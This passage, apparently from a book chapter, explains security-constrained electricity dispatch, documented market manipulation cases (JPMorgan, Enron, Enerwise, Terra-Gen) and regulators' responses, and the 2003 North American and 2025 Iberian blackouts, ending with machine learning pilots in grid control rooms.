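Here $p_i^{\max}$ is the most plant $i$ can produce, $f_l$ is the power flowing along line $l$, and $F_l$ is the most that line can carry. The method is called security-constrained economic dispatch. "Security" refers to contingency analysis, which checks that the grid could cope if, say, a line failed (Texas A&M University lecture slides, 2025). The line limits are true constraints, because an overloaded line can fail and help start a blackout.

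Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW). Plant A, at the far end of a power line, offers 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Plant B, inside the city, offers 100 MW at $50.

| | Output of A | Output of B | Cost per hour | Price at A | Price in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,500 | $50 | $50 |
| Line carries at most 60 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | $5,700 | $20 | $50 |

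The limit adds $1,200 an hour because 40 MW has to come from B instead of A.

The local price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt at a given place. Without the line limit, A is already at full output, so an extra megawatt anywhere would come from B at $50. With the limit, A has spare capacity but can't send any more power to the city, so the price falls to $20 at A and stays at $50 in the city. *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (Savitski, 2019) explains that customers pay the price where they take power and plants receive the price where they deliver it. The city therefore pays $7,500 an hour and the plants receive $5,700. The remaining $1,800 is the value of the line's scarce capacity, at $30 for each of its 60 MW.

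The program minimises the sum of the offers, which are only a proxy for production costs. PJM's *Dispatch Signal & Locational Marginal Pricing (LMP)* (2022), a training course for plant staff, explains that PJM bases its instructions to each plant on the offers it has received. If B knows the line is full, it can raise its offer from $50 to $80 without losing any sales. The program chooses the same outputs, which are still the cheapest given the offers, but the city's bill rises by $4,500 an hour, of which B gets $2,700.

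Market rules cap offers to limit such increases. But a company can also gain by making a plant look cheaper than it is, if the company has another way to get paid once the program has chosen the plant.

### Payments that make a plant whole

Many gas-fired plants can't run below a minimum output, and starting them costs money. The operator may need such a plant for the evening peak even when the day's prices won't cover its costs. Its owner would have little reason to offer it without some guarantee of recovering those costs.

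California's guarantee is called bid cost recovery, a form of "make-whole payment". FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) in the JPMorgan case gives the example of a plant that offers power at $50 per MWh on a day when the market price is $30. If CAISO has committed the plant to run, CAISO pays it the remaining $20 per MWh. The guarantee covers the plant's offer, which may be more than its real cost. At the time, CAISO let owners price a plant's minimum output at up to twice its estimated cost.

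JPMorgan's energy unit acquired the rights to sell the output of several gas-fired plants in Southern California when the bank bought Bear Stearns in 2008. It owed about $170 million a year in rent for these rights. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and running them often cost more than the usual market price of $30 to $35. To gain experience before taking over the plants from a tenant, JPMorgan also rented two units at Huntington Beach in 2010. CAISO rarely called on these two units, and they lost money for eight months.

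On 8 September 2010 a team in Houston began what FERC calls Strategy A. One of the Huntington Beach units could produce between 91 MW and about 225 MW, and its bids worked like this:

1. JPMorgan priced the first 91 MW at $8,199 an hour, twice the estimated cost. That is about $90 per MWh.
2. For everything above 91 MW, it offered −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed. In effect, it offered to pay CAISO to take the power.
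3. CAISO's program chose the unit for the next day because the combination looked cheap. At full output the offers came to $8,199 minus $4,020, or about $19 per MWh.
4. On the day itself, JPMorgan bid to buy back the power above 91 MW at about 120% of the previous day's price. The current price was usually lower than that, so the program accepted and cut the unit to its minimum.
5. CAISO's payment formula included a factor for how much of the chosen output above the minimum the unit had delivered. That factor was now zero, so the formula largely ignored the −$30 offers. It also let JPMorgan collect its full price for the first 91 MW and keep the market revenue for the same power.

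JPMorgan never had to pay the $30 it had offered, because plants receive the market price even when they offer less. The program had chosen a plant that appeared to offer 225 MW cheaply, but CAISO ended up paying a high price for 91 MW.

FERC gives the accounts of one unit for 22 September 2010:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales in the day-ahead market | $143,930 |
| Power bought back on the day | −$71,968 |
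| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

Over six months the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. An internal JPMorgan spreadsheet from October 2010 projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the bids kept working at all the California plants. JPMorgan's staff called this a "blue sky" estimate.

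California's electricity customers ultimately paid for this. FERC's enforcement staff also concluded that the −$30 offers displaced other plants and changed market prices, so competitors that bid honestly may have lost sales.

### Physical limits as leverage

FERC's staff investigated 12 of JPMorgan's strategies in California and the Midwest. The company began 10 of them during the investigation. Several exploited the program's constraints, particularly those that protect power plants from instructions they can't carry out.

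A large plant can't stop instantly, so CAISO's program allows it time to reduce its output. In April 2011 JPMorgan began offering power at −$30 per MWh for the last hours of the day, and the program chose JPMorgan's plants. For the next day, JPMorgan bid $999 per MWh between midnight and 2 am, when the market price was about $12. The program scheduled only one day at a time, so it had already committed to having the plants at high output at midnight when it received the second set of bids. CAISO then had to buy their power at $999 per MWh while they slowed down.

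JPMorgan tried a similar scheme at its Kinder Jackson plant in Michigan. On a Saturday in October 2010, it learned that MISO had chosen the plant to run for the last four hours of Sunday. It then changed its bids for Monday, raising the plant's minimum running time from four hours to 20 and its price for 14 of those hours from $80 to $1,000. MISO's program would have kept the plant running to meet the new minimum. The payments would have come to about $2.5 million, while the gas would have cost $123,000. A member of MISO's staff noticed and overrode the program. JPMorgan's own compliance staff had written the day before that a 20-hour minimum did not match the plant's design and broke MISO's rules.

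The rule against stopping a plant too soon is sensible, but here it relied on a limit declared by the company that profited from it. MISO could have checked each declared minimum against the plant's engineering records, or refused changes made after the program had committed the plant.

MISO's payment rules did block one strategy. In February 2011 JPMorgan alternated its hourly prices between about $10 and as much as $178 so that the program would keep the plant running through the expensive hours. MISO didn't make the extra payments, and JPMorgan stopped after losing $139,000 in a day.

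Companies in these markets can't see each other's bids, but they receive a daily report of which of their own bids succeeded. FERC's staff concluded that JPMorgan used those reports to test how the software responded to its bids, and could usually predict the response. Any controller that follows fixed rules and reports its decisions every day can be tested in the same way.

### Enron's false schedules

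The energy trader Enron had exploited an earlier version of California's market during the power crisis of 2000 and 2001. CAISO paid companies whose schedules relieved a congested line. In the two-plant example, space on the line is worth $30 per MWh. A company that schedules 10 MW in the opposite direction, from the city towards A, appears to free 10 MW of space and could earn $300 an hour, even if the power never moves and the line stays as full as before.

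Enron's traders called one of their schemes "Death Star". It earned money for relieving congestion without moving any energy or relieving any congestion, according to a memo by company lawyers quoted by the news site AccessWDUN (2002). *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022) adds that traders deliberately overloaded parts of the grid and then collected payments for relieving them. The memo may be wrong in some details, since other Enron lawyers questioned its account of the schemes, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*.

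Other traders probably used Enron's tactics too. NS Energy, a trade publication, reports that CAISO found trades resembling Death Star at 21 companies and public utilities. The resemblance doesn't prove intent, since a firm may have ordinary reasons to schedule power in both directions. FERC's staff nevertheless found that many strategies used by Enron and others broke the California market's existing rules against gaming. The staff later recommended that Enron forfeit more than $1.6 billion, which a FERC chronology of the crisis describes as all its profit in the western states from 1997 to 2003.

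### Stadium lights and paper mills

Grid operators also pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. They measure the reduction as

$$\text{reduction} = \text{baseline} - \text{actual use},$$

where the baseline estimates what the customer would have used otherwise. Nobody can observe that amount, and raising the baseline by a megawatt pays as well as saving one.

Enerwise, a company that organised reductions in electricity use, signed up the Maryland Stadium Authority, owner of the Baltimore Orioles' ballpark. One of PJM's methods set a customer's baseline from its electricity use in the hours around an event on the same day. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) in the Enerwise case, stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could beforehand. Before a one-hour test in August 2009, the staff switched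 on the stadium lights and ventilation, then shut them down 15 minutes before the test began.

They did the same before three real emergencies in 2010, using more power just when the grid was about to run short. On 24 September, people in Baltimore noticed that the stadium lights were on with no Orioles game that day and told PJM. PJM refused to use the same-day baseline for those events, so leaving the lights on earned them nothing. Measured against a different baseline, the stadium had still delivered its promised reduction.

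The $20,726 of unjust profit that FERC identified came from a reduction that Enerwise had promised. The reduction required two generators to run together, and Enerwise knew they might cut out. For the 2009 test, its engineer bypassed a sensor so that both would keep running, then restored the setting. The generators passed, but the test couldn't establish what they would do in an emergency without the engineer there to bypass the sensor. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls.

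A baseline taken from earlier days is harder to inflate at two hours' notice, but companies have found ways to do it. In New England, the operator set a separate baseline for each site (FERC, 2013). FERC accused an energy consultant, Richard Silkman, of helping a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, inflate its baseline so that it could claim larger cuts later. The case ended in a settlement, which is listed in FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* (2020). According to a FERC order, the agency accused another mill, Lincoln, of running its own generators less during the baseline period, which would have made the mill draw more power from the grid.

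Some reductions may not have existed. Voltus, another company that organised reductions, agreed in January 2025 to pay $18 million over allegations that it had registered customers without their knowledge, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* (2025). Customers registered this way would not have cut their electricity use if MISO had called on them. MISO could have discovered this by telephoning a sample of them.

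### Market monitors

Electricity markets have market monitors, a safeguard that delivery and ride-hailing platforms mostly lack. These specialists look for abuse, question companies about their bids and refer suspicious cases to FERC. CAISO's monitor is an internal department, while other operators rely on outside firms such as Potomac Economics. Monitors can see every company's bids, so they can compare one plant's bids with those of the whole market. The Oxford researchers who audited Uber, by contrast, had to piece together the records of 258 drivers.

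CAISO says it detected JPMorgan's bidding in January 2011, four months after the bidding began (Electricity Forum, *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*). In March, CAISO asked FERC to approve a rule change that would end Strategy A, and FERC agreed. By early April, JPMorgan was using the midnight trap. CAISO and MISO had to request five rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of JPMorgan's bids. FERC let the changes take effect early, usually from the day of the request, so that the company could not keep collecting payments while a request was pending.

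Also in 2011, CAISO found a flaw in the formula for bid cost recovery that certain bidding practices had made worse. It corrected the formula and recalculated past payments, which would recover about $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

Repairs this quick are an achievement, given that Chinese riders waited years for changes to their deadlines. But each one closed a single gap, and JPMorgan's traders could look for another the next morning. The operator had to anticipate every weakness to stop traders who needed only one.

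Monitors also depend on companies to answer honestly. In March 2011, CAISO's monitor asked JPMorgan for the spreadsheets it used to judge whether its plants were profitable, but did not receive the daily estimates until October. CAISO fined JPMorgan $486,000 for the delay. FERC separately suspended for six months the company's right to sell power at market rates, over statements that broke FERC's rules, according to FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2013). In a smaller case in April 2026, the utility Interstate Power and Light agreed to pay $70,000 over false information given to the monitor Potomac Economics about power-plant outages, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* (2026).

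JPMorgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million. It paid a $285 million penalty to the US Treasury and returned $125 million in alleged unjust profits, nearly all of it to CAISO. That money went to the people buying electricity in 2013, not necessarily the same people who had overpaid in 2010.

The penalty looks large, but its deterrent effect depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company can gain $125 million, and will have to pay $410 million if the regulator catches it. With a probability $p$ of being caught, its expected profit in millions of dollars is

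$$125 - 410\,p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below about 30%. A monitor who sees every bid and catches most schemes therefore does more to deter them than a modest increase in the fine.

### Batteries that left the market

A recent case involved Terra-Gen, a renewable-energy company with a 65 MW battery system beside wind turbines in Kern County, California. It sold CAISO a service called "regulation down", in which a battery has to absorb power from the grid when there is slightly too much. The company agreed to this a day ahead and had to leave the battery under CAISO's automatic control for the hours it had sold.

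When batteries absorb power, their operator buys it at the current price. FERC's staff found that when prices were high, Terra-Gen disconnected the batteries from automatic control or reported outages without a valid reason. According to Utility Dive (2026), Terra-Gen didn't do this when CAISO wanted the batteries to sell power. It gained $681,007 over 262 hours, or about $2,600 an hour.

CAISO charged Terra-Gen for failing to follow instructions, but the charges were smaller than the cost of buying the power. A large enough saving could outweigh them, just as it could outweigh the penalty for the dangerous junction in the courier example. A charge that rose with the market price would have removed the incentive to deviate from instructions.

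*FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators' Failure to Provide Value* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, quotes an email from the executive who devised the practice, saying "we will leave the market" if CAISO called on the battery when prices were high. CAISO's monitor contacted Terra-Gen in mid-2022, almost two years after the practice began. CAISO had noticed JPMorgan's bids within four months, but Terra-Gen's practice was harder to notice because it occurred in fewer than 2% of the hours in that period and batteries do sometimes break down.

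After the monitor's call, the executive wrote to colleagues that "we did violate the tariff", meaning CAISO's published rules. Terra-Gen then omitted the violation from a report to FERC that had to list known violations. In April 2026 the company agreed to return the profit and pay a $4.95 million penalty. It admitted breaking CAISO's rules and misleading FERC, but neither admitted nor denied manipulating the market.

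### Following the published rules

JPMorgan had a better defence than Terra-Gen, at least in California. Its prices stayed within CAISO's limits, and CAISO's own software chose the plants and calculated the payments. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a legal analysis, observes that the bids appeared consistent with the rules and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. Gary Ackerman, a trade group's spokesman, had made a similar argument about Enron. CorpWatch's *Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis* quotes him as saying that traders "were probing different spots to see what worked".

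Companies need to know in advance what the law forbids, and these markets rely on them to look for profitable ways to run their plants. Ledgerwood, Harris and colleagues (2011) warn in *Defining Market Manipulation in a Post-REMIT World* that prosecuting legitimate strategies could do as much damage as manipulation does.

Under FERC's approach, traders can obey every published rule and still be guilty of manipulation. After Enron, Congress gave FERC broad authority in 2005 to prohibit manipulation, and FERC's rule covers any deliberate scheme that works as a fraud. FERC argued in its JPMorgan order that no list of banned tactics could be complete, and that a regulator limited to such a list could punish only misconduct it had already identified. It also argued that actions, like words, can deceive. In its view, the −$30 offers misled CAISO because they made the plants appear economical in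 CAISO's software, when JPMorgan expected to profit from payments outside the market.

It is still hard to tell a fraudulent bid from a clever one. Ledgerwood and colleagues define a major form of manipulation as deliberately losing money on trades that set a price in order to gain on a related position. JPMorgan's bids resemble this, since they lost money at market prices and earned far more elsewhere. But a loss alone can't show that a bid was fraudulent, because honest plants also lose money at market prices, and make-whole payments exist to cover those losses.

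The evidence that the traders sought the make-whole payments is stronger. An internal presentation described a successful new strategy that captured them. When CAISO's monitor asked about the bids, JPMorgan's traders said they wanted CAISO to choose the plants and did not mention the payments. The monitor then asked why they hadn't agreed to accept any market price, which would have made the program even more likely to choose the plants than an offer of −$30 did. They replied that this might pay too little. They did not mention that it would also have made the plants ineligible for bid cost recovery.

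CAISO still bears some responsibility, because it wrote a formula that paid twice for the same power. But JPMorgan built a business plan on that flaw instead of reporting it.

JPMorgan settled, so its case never tested FERC's argument in court, but a larger case might. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and affiliated companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million they had received for energy-efficiency projects in PJM and MISO. FERC found that the projects did not reduce energy use, and National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged 'Brazen' Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) quotes FERC's description of a "worthless paper-shuffling scheme". The penalty equals almost four-fifths of the combined total of all other penalties FERC has assessed since 2007, excluding a few that, like this one, are still pending.

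American Efficient has challenged both the findings and FERC's authority. It argued that FERC's process violated its constitutional right to a jury trial, but a federal court refused in November 2025 to halt the proceedings (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Enforcement*, 2026). FERC also found that the company broke PJM's and MISO's published rules, so a court could rule against it without deciding whether a firm that follows every rule can still commit fraud.

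## Blackouts: what control rooms could not see or control in 2003 and 2025

The limits in a dispatch program protect the grid only if operators know which lines and plants are working and the limits cover everything that can go wrong. On 14 August 2003, a utility in Ohio lost track of the state of its own grid, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On 28 April 2025, Spain's operators had no way to lower a rising voltage fast enough, and the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

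### How a control room follows the grid

Sensors at power plants and substations report voltages, power flows and the positions of switches, every few seconds in some systems and every few minutes in others. The readings are incomplete and never agree exactly. Many control rooms therefore run a state estimator, a program that combines the readings with a model of the network. It usually looks for the state of the grid, $x$, that minimises

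$$\sum_k \left(\frac{z_k - h_k(x)}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_k$ is the reading from meter $k$, $h_k(x)$ is what that meter should show if the grid is in state $x$, and $\sigma_k$ is the meter's typical error.

Suppose meters show 100 MW entering a substation, and 62 MW and 41 MW leaving on two lines. These readings can't all be right, because the power in must equal the power out. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 101 MW in, with 61 MW and 40 MW out. But if the program's model of the grid includes a line that is out of service, there may be no state of the grid that comes close to the readings, and the program fails to find a solution.

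Contingency analysis starts from this estimate and simulates the loss of each important line or plant. For example, if two parallel lines carry 60 MW each and can carry at most 100 MW each, losing one would overload the other, which would have to carry 120 MW. In North America, operators must keep the grid able to survive any single loss, and after one occurs they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next. Since nobody can watch thousands of readings, alarms alert operators when a switch changes position or a measurement passes a limit.

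Operators can respond by changing plants' output, switching lines or voltage equipment, or cutting back power trades. As a last resort, they can cut off some customers (load-shedding).

### 14 August 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The day was hot but not exceptional. The grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures just before 15:05, when the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost its first major line, but an hour later nobody could have stopped the collapse.

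| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 15:05 | A first major line fails at 44% of its rated capacity |
| 15:32 | A second fails at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third fails at 93% |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | Smaller lines fail as power shifts onto them |
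| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure, since the transfer carried the same fault to the backup.

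Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed everything running. The alarm system was still frozen, but the technicians did not know it had failed and did not check with the control room. The operators did not know either, because they also received no alarms when the grid was running normally. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

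Most of FirstEnergy's other monitoring still worked, and its neighbours were receiving accurate data. At 14:32 one of them, the utility AEP, called about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and reported no problem. AEP called again at 15:19, after its equipment had confirmed the event, and got the same answer. A minute later AEP's staff dismissed their own correct reading as a "fluke".

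More clues came in by phone. The Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes and warned that it might shut down. A tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line touch a tree, but named the wrong line. At 15:42 an operator finally told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating on the computers. Even at 15:56, when PJM called about an overload on the Sammis-Star line, FirstEnergy's staff thought AEP must have lost equipment. The FirstEnergy staff rarely shared clues, and one of the key operators sat across the hall.

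FirstEnergy and its neighbours also disagreed about how much that line could carry. FirstEnergy used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of total electrical load, while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have exceeded PJM's emergency limit but reached only 92% of FirstEnergy's limit.

#### MISO's missing lines

MISO should have provided an independent check, but its estimator failed at 12:15 because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, and fixed the problem by about 13:00, but forgot to switch the runs back on before going to lunch.

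Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed in southern Ohio, and the model still counted it as working. When an engineer asked about the line, an operator mistakenly said it was in service. MISO did not call PJM to check until about 15:29, and MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The failed line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because the wrong entry in the model kept MISO from testing the rest of the region.

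#### Trees, relays and the demand that nobody cut

All three major lines failed below their rated limits because they touched overgrown trees. A line's rating assumes clear space beneath it, and a test that removes one line at a time gives little warning when several lines share a hidden weakness. FirstEnergy trimmed its trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry.

The smaller lines then overheated and sagged. When the load on Sammis-Star passed 120% of its rating, its protective relay measured low voltage and high current, the usual signs of a short circuit, and disconnected the line. Relays across the region reacted to overloads in the same way, each protecting its own line but pushing more power onto the others. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, lasted up to four days in some places and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

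The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star disconnected. That was about 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of what the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators never did it manually. Operators would need to be very sure of their information before blacking out about a fifth of the area, and for most of the afternoon FirstEnergy's operators thought the grid was fine.

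### Rules with penalties

In 2003 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, wrote the reliability rules but could not enforce them. Its investigators found seven violations by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM. MISO lacked clear authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed its operating agreement. The Task Force's main recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

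Congress provided for binding standards in 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC's standards now set minimum distances between major lines and vegetation. In 2018, almost 15 years after the blackout, they also began requiring control rooms to have a monitor that warns operators when the alarm system fails. This requirement responds directly to the 2003 alarm failure at FirstEnergy, which had no such monitor.

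### Voltage and reactive power

Spain's 2025 blackout began with excessive voltage rather than a shortage of power. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the grid, and equipment disconnects to prevent damage if it gets too high.

Controlling voltage depends on reactive power, which is measured in megavars (Mvar). This is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse, and it does no useful work for customers. Producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

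A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a nearly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 80 at full load, a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, 20 Mvar, and its net production is 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

Conventional plants can continuously adjust how much reactive power they absorb. Modern wind and solar farms can too, within limits, but Spanish rules at the time required them to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 Mvar while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. Portugal already required such farms to help control voltage. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and blacked out because of its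 connection to Spain.

### 28 April 2025: a remedy that raised the voltage

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), they came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and the two leaders worked for operators outside the affected countries. The panel included one member from Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. Red Eléctrica and the CNMC were soon on opposite sides of a legal case, so their agreement on the technical account makes it somewhat more credible.

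At midday wind and solar made up about 70% of Spain's generation. Power and voltage on the grid then swung back and forth in two separate oscillations. The first began at 12:03 and lasted five minutes, with each cycle taking about 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced it to unstable electronic converters in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19, when the Iberian grid swung against eastern Europe's about every five seconds.

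Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Both steps reduced the current on each line, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. These actions were reasonable at the time.

The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32. The following sequence comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's summary of it, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

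| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar farms cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
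| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further, causing more plants to disconnect. Voltage fell to zero at 12:33:30, according to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (Committee for the analysis of the electricity crisis, 2025). More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

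Spain had more shunt reactors that could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58% of its reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to decide on and switch each remaining reactor by hand. Spanish rules also let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit was 420. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435, which left no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which they could disconnect. Others disconnected even earlier because their protection settings were wrong.

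Operators could not see all the generation they were losing. Data from two solar equipment manufacturers showed rooftop panels disconnecting as the voltage rose. Operators had little information about these panels and no control over them.

Automatic load-shedding worked as designed, but it could not stop the 2025 collapse and made it worse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power, in which cutting off customers restores the balance, and it might have saved the grid in 2003. In 2025, Bialek explains, the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting it off pushed the voltage still higher.

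UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in speed. This finding counts against commentators who blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. Renewable energy was part of the problem mainly because of the rules under which it operated.

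### The dispute over blame

Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to control voltage, which Bialek says was fewer than usual. Few were in the south, where the voltage problem began, and distant plants help little because voltage is largely local. Balkan Green Energy News reports the government committee's finding that one of the ten dropped out the afternoon before and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it in time. Several of the remaining plants responded inadequately, and some produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

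Red Eléctrica (2025) says that the scheduled plants were sufficient. The generating companies say that their plants followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned an analysis from Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas University, and gave them data that some other investigators lacked. Their analysis may be sound, but it was done for one side of the dispute.

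Both sides could be describing the same shortage. Suppose the grid needs to absorb 900 Mvar and ten plants have each promised to absorb 100. Their promises add up to more than enough, but they absorb only 800 Mvar if each delivers 80. Red Eléctrica can blame the plants for absorbing 200 Mvar less than they promised, and the plants can say that a careful operator would have scheduled 12 of them.

Who is right depends partly on what Red Eléctrica knew about the plants' earlier performance. The expert panel found that several large generators had met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time and faced no financial consequences when they fell short. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports the CNMC's view that some apparent breaches had lasted for "prolonged periods of time". If so, both Red Eléctrica and the regulator should have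 had a chance to notice them.

The panel assigned no legal responsibility. In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica, along with 19 against power plants owned by companies including Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reports that the CNMC soon added more, including 11 against Endesa, and repeated that the blackout had several causes. Red Eléctrica's *Statement of defence regarding the CNMC sanctioning proceeding* (2026) denies any breach, calls the accusations too vague to answer and alleges a conflict of interest inside the CNMC.

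Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about 50 of the cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposed fines are for minor infringements and can't exceed €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts only three "very serious" cases, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and one against Iberdrola.

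### Cheap energy and missing voltage control

A dispatch program that balances energy at the lowest cost can leave the grid short of voltage control. Suppose a region needs 500 MW at noon. Solar farms offer 600 MW for free, and a gas plant that can't run below 100 MW charges €80 per MWh. The region also needs 150 Mvar of reactive power absorption that it can adjust as the voltage changes.

| Schedule | Solar | Gas | Energy cost per hour | Adjustable absorption |
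|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest energy | 500 MW | 0 | €0 | 0 |
| Gas plant must run | 400 MW | 100 MW | €8,000 | 150 Mvar |
| Solar farms control voltage | 500 MW | 0 | €0, plus any payment for the service | 150 Mvar |

The first schedule meets demand and overloads no line, so a program with only those constraints will choose it. Spain tries to correct for this in a second step, in which Red Eléctrica adds plants that the market did not choose but the grid needs. That step works only if Red Eléctrica correctly judges how many plants to add and where, and if those plants then perform as required.

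Running more gas plants is expensive and wastes solar power. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas to keep the grid stable. In November 2026 the CNMC cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of that extra gas, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The same regulator is pursuing Red Eléctrica over a blackout and penalising it for the cost of preventing another. Both positions may be justified, since an operator can be careless one month and wasteful the next. But the accounts show the cost of extra gas every day and don't show the blackouts it prevents, so an incentive based mainly on cost will push the operator to schedule less gas.

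The third schedule avoids most of this conflict. Red Eléctrica has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and the expert panel recommends that generators do so wherever possible. The panel also recommends using automatic shunt reactors, keeping Spain to the 420-kilovolt limit, and checking plants' protection settings. These recommendations are voluntary, so enforcement will depend on national regulators, much as enforcement of NERC's rules depended on Congress.

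Restoring power also takes practice. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid failed, and communications broke down at some local networks and power plants. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC has since warned that nobody had fully tested the restoration process. The panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years.

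### Machine learning in the control room

Grid operators already use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and those forecasts influence which plants run. Letting a learned program choose the control actions is a much bigger step. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that CAISO would pilot Genie, generative AI software from the company OATI. The pilot was meant to help engineers analyse reports of equipment outages. Engineers had been searching these reports by keyword and entering them into other software by hand. Genie might later make some decisions itself.

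RTE, the French grid operator, has organised competitions in which controllers trained by machine learning run simulated grids. A controller can reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations, and there may be tens of thousands of possible changes. Strong entries in the 2020 competition narrowed these to a few hundred and simulated promising ones before acting, which worked better than relying on a trained network alone.

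Marot and colleagues, who helped run the competitions, wrote in *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2022) that operators would stay in charge for the foreseeable future because grids must be so reliable. Their competition let a controller warn a human when it had low confidence in its own upcoming actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so a controller that asked for help constantly would have none left when it most needed help. Waymo's stranded cars had no such limit on their requests when they overwhelmed their remote assistants.

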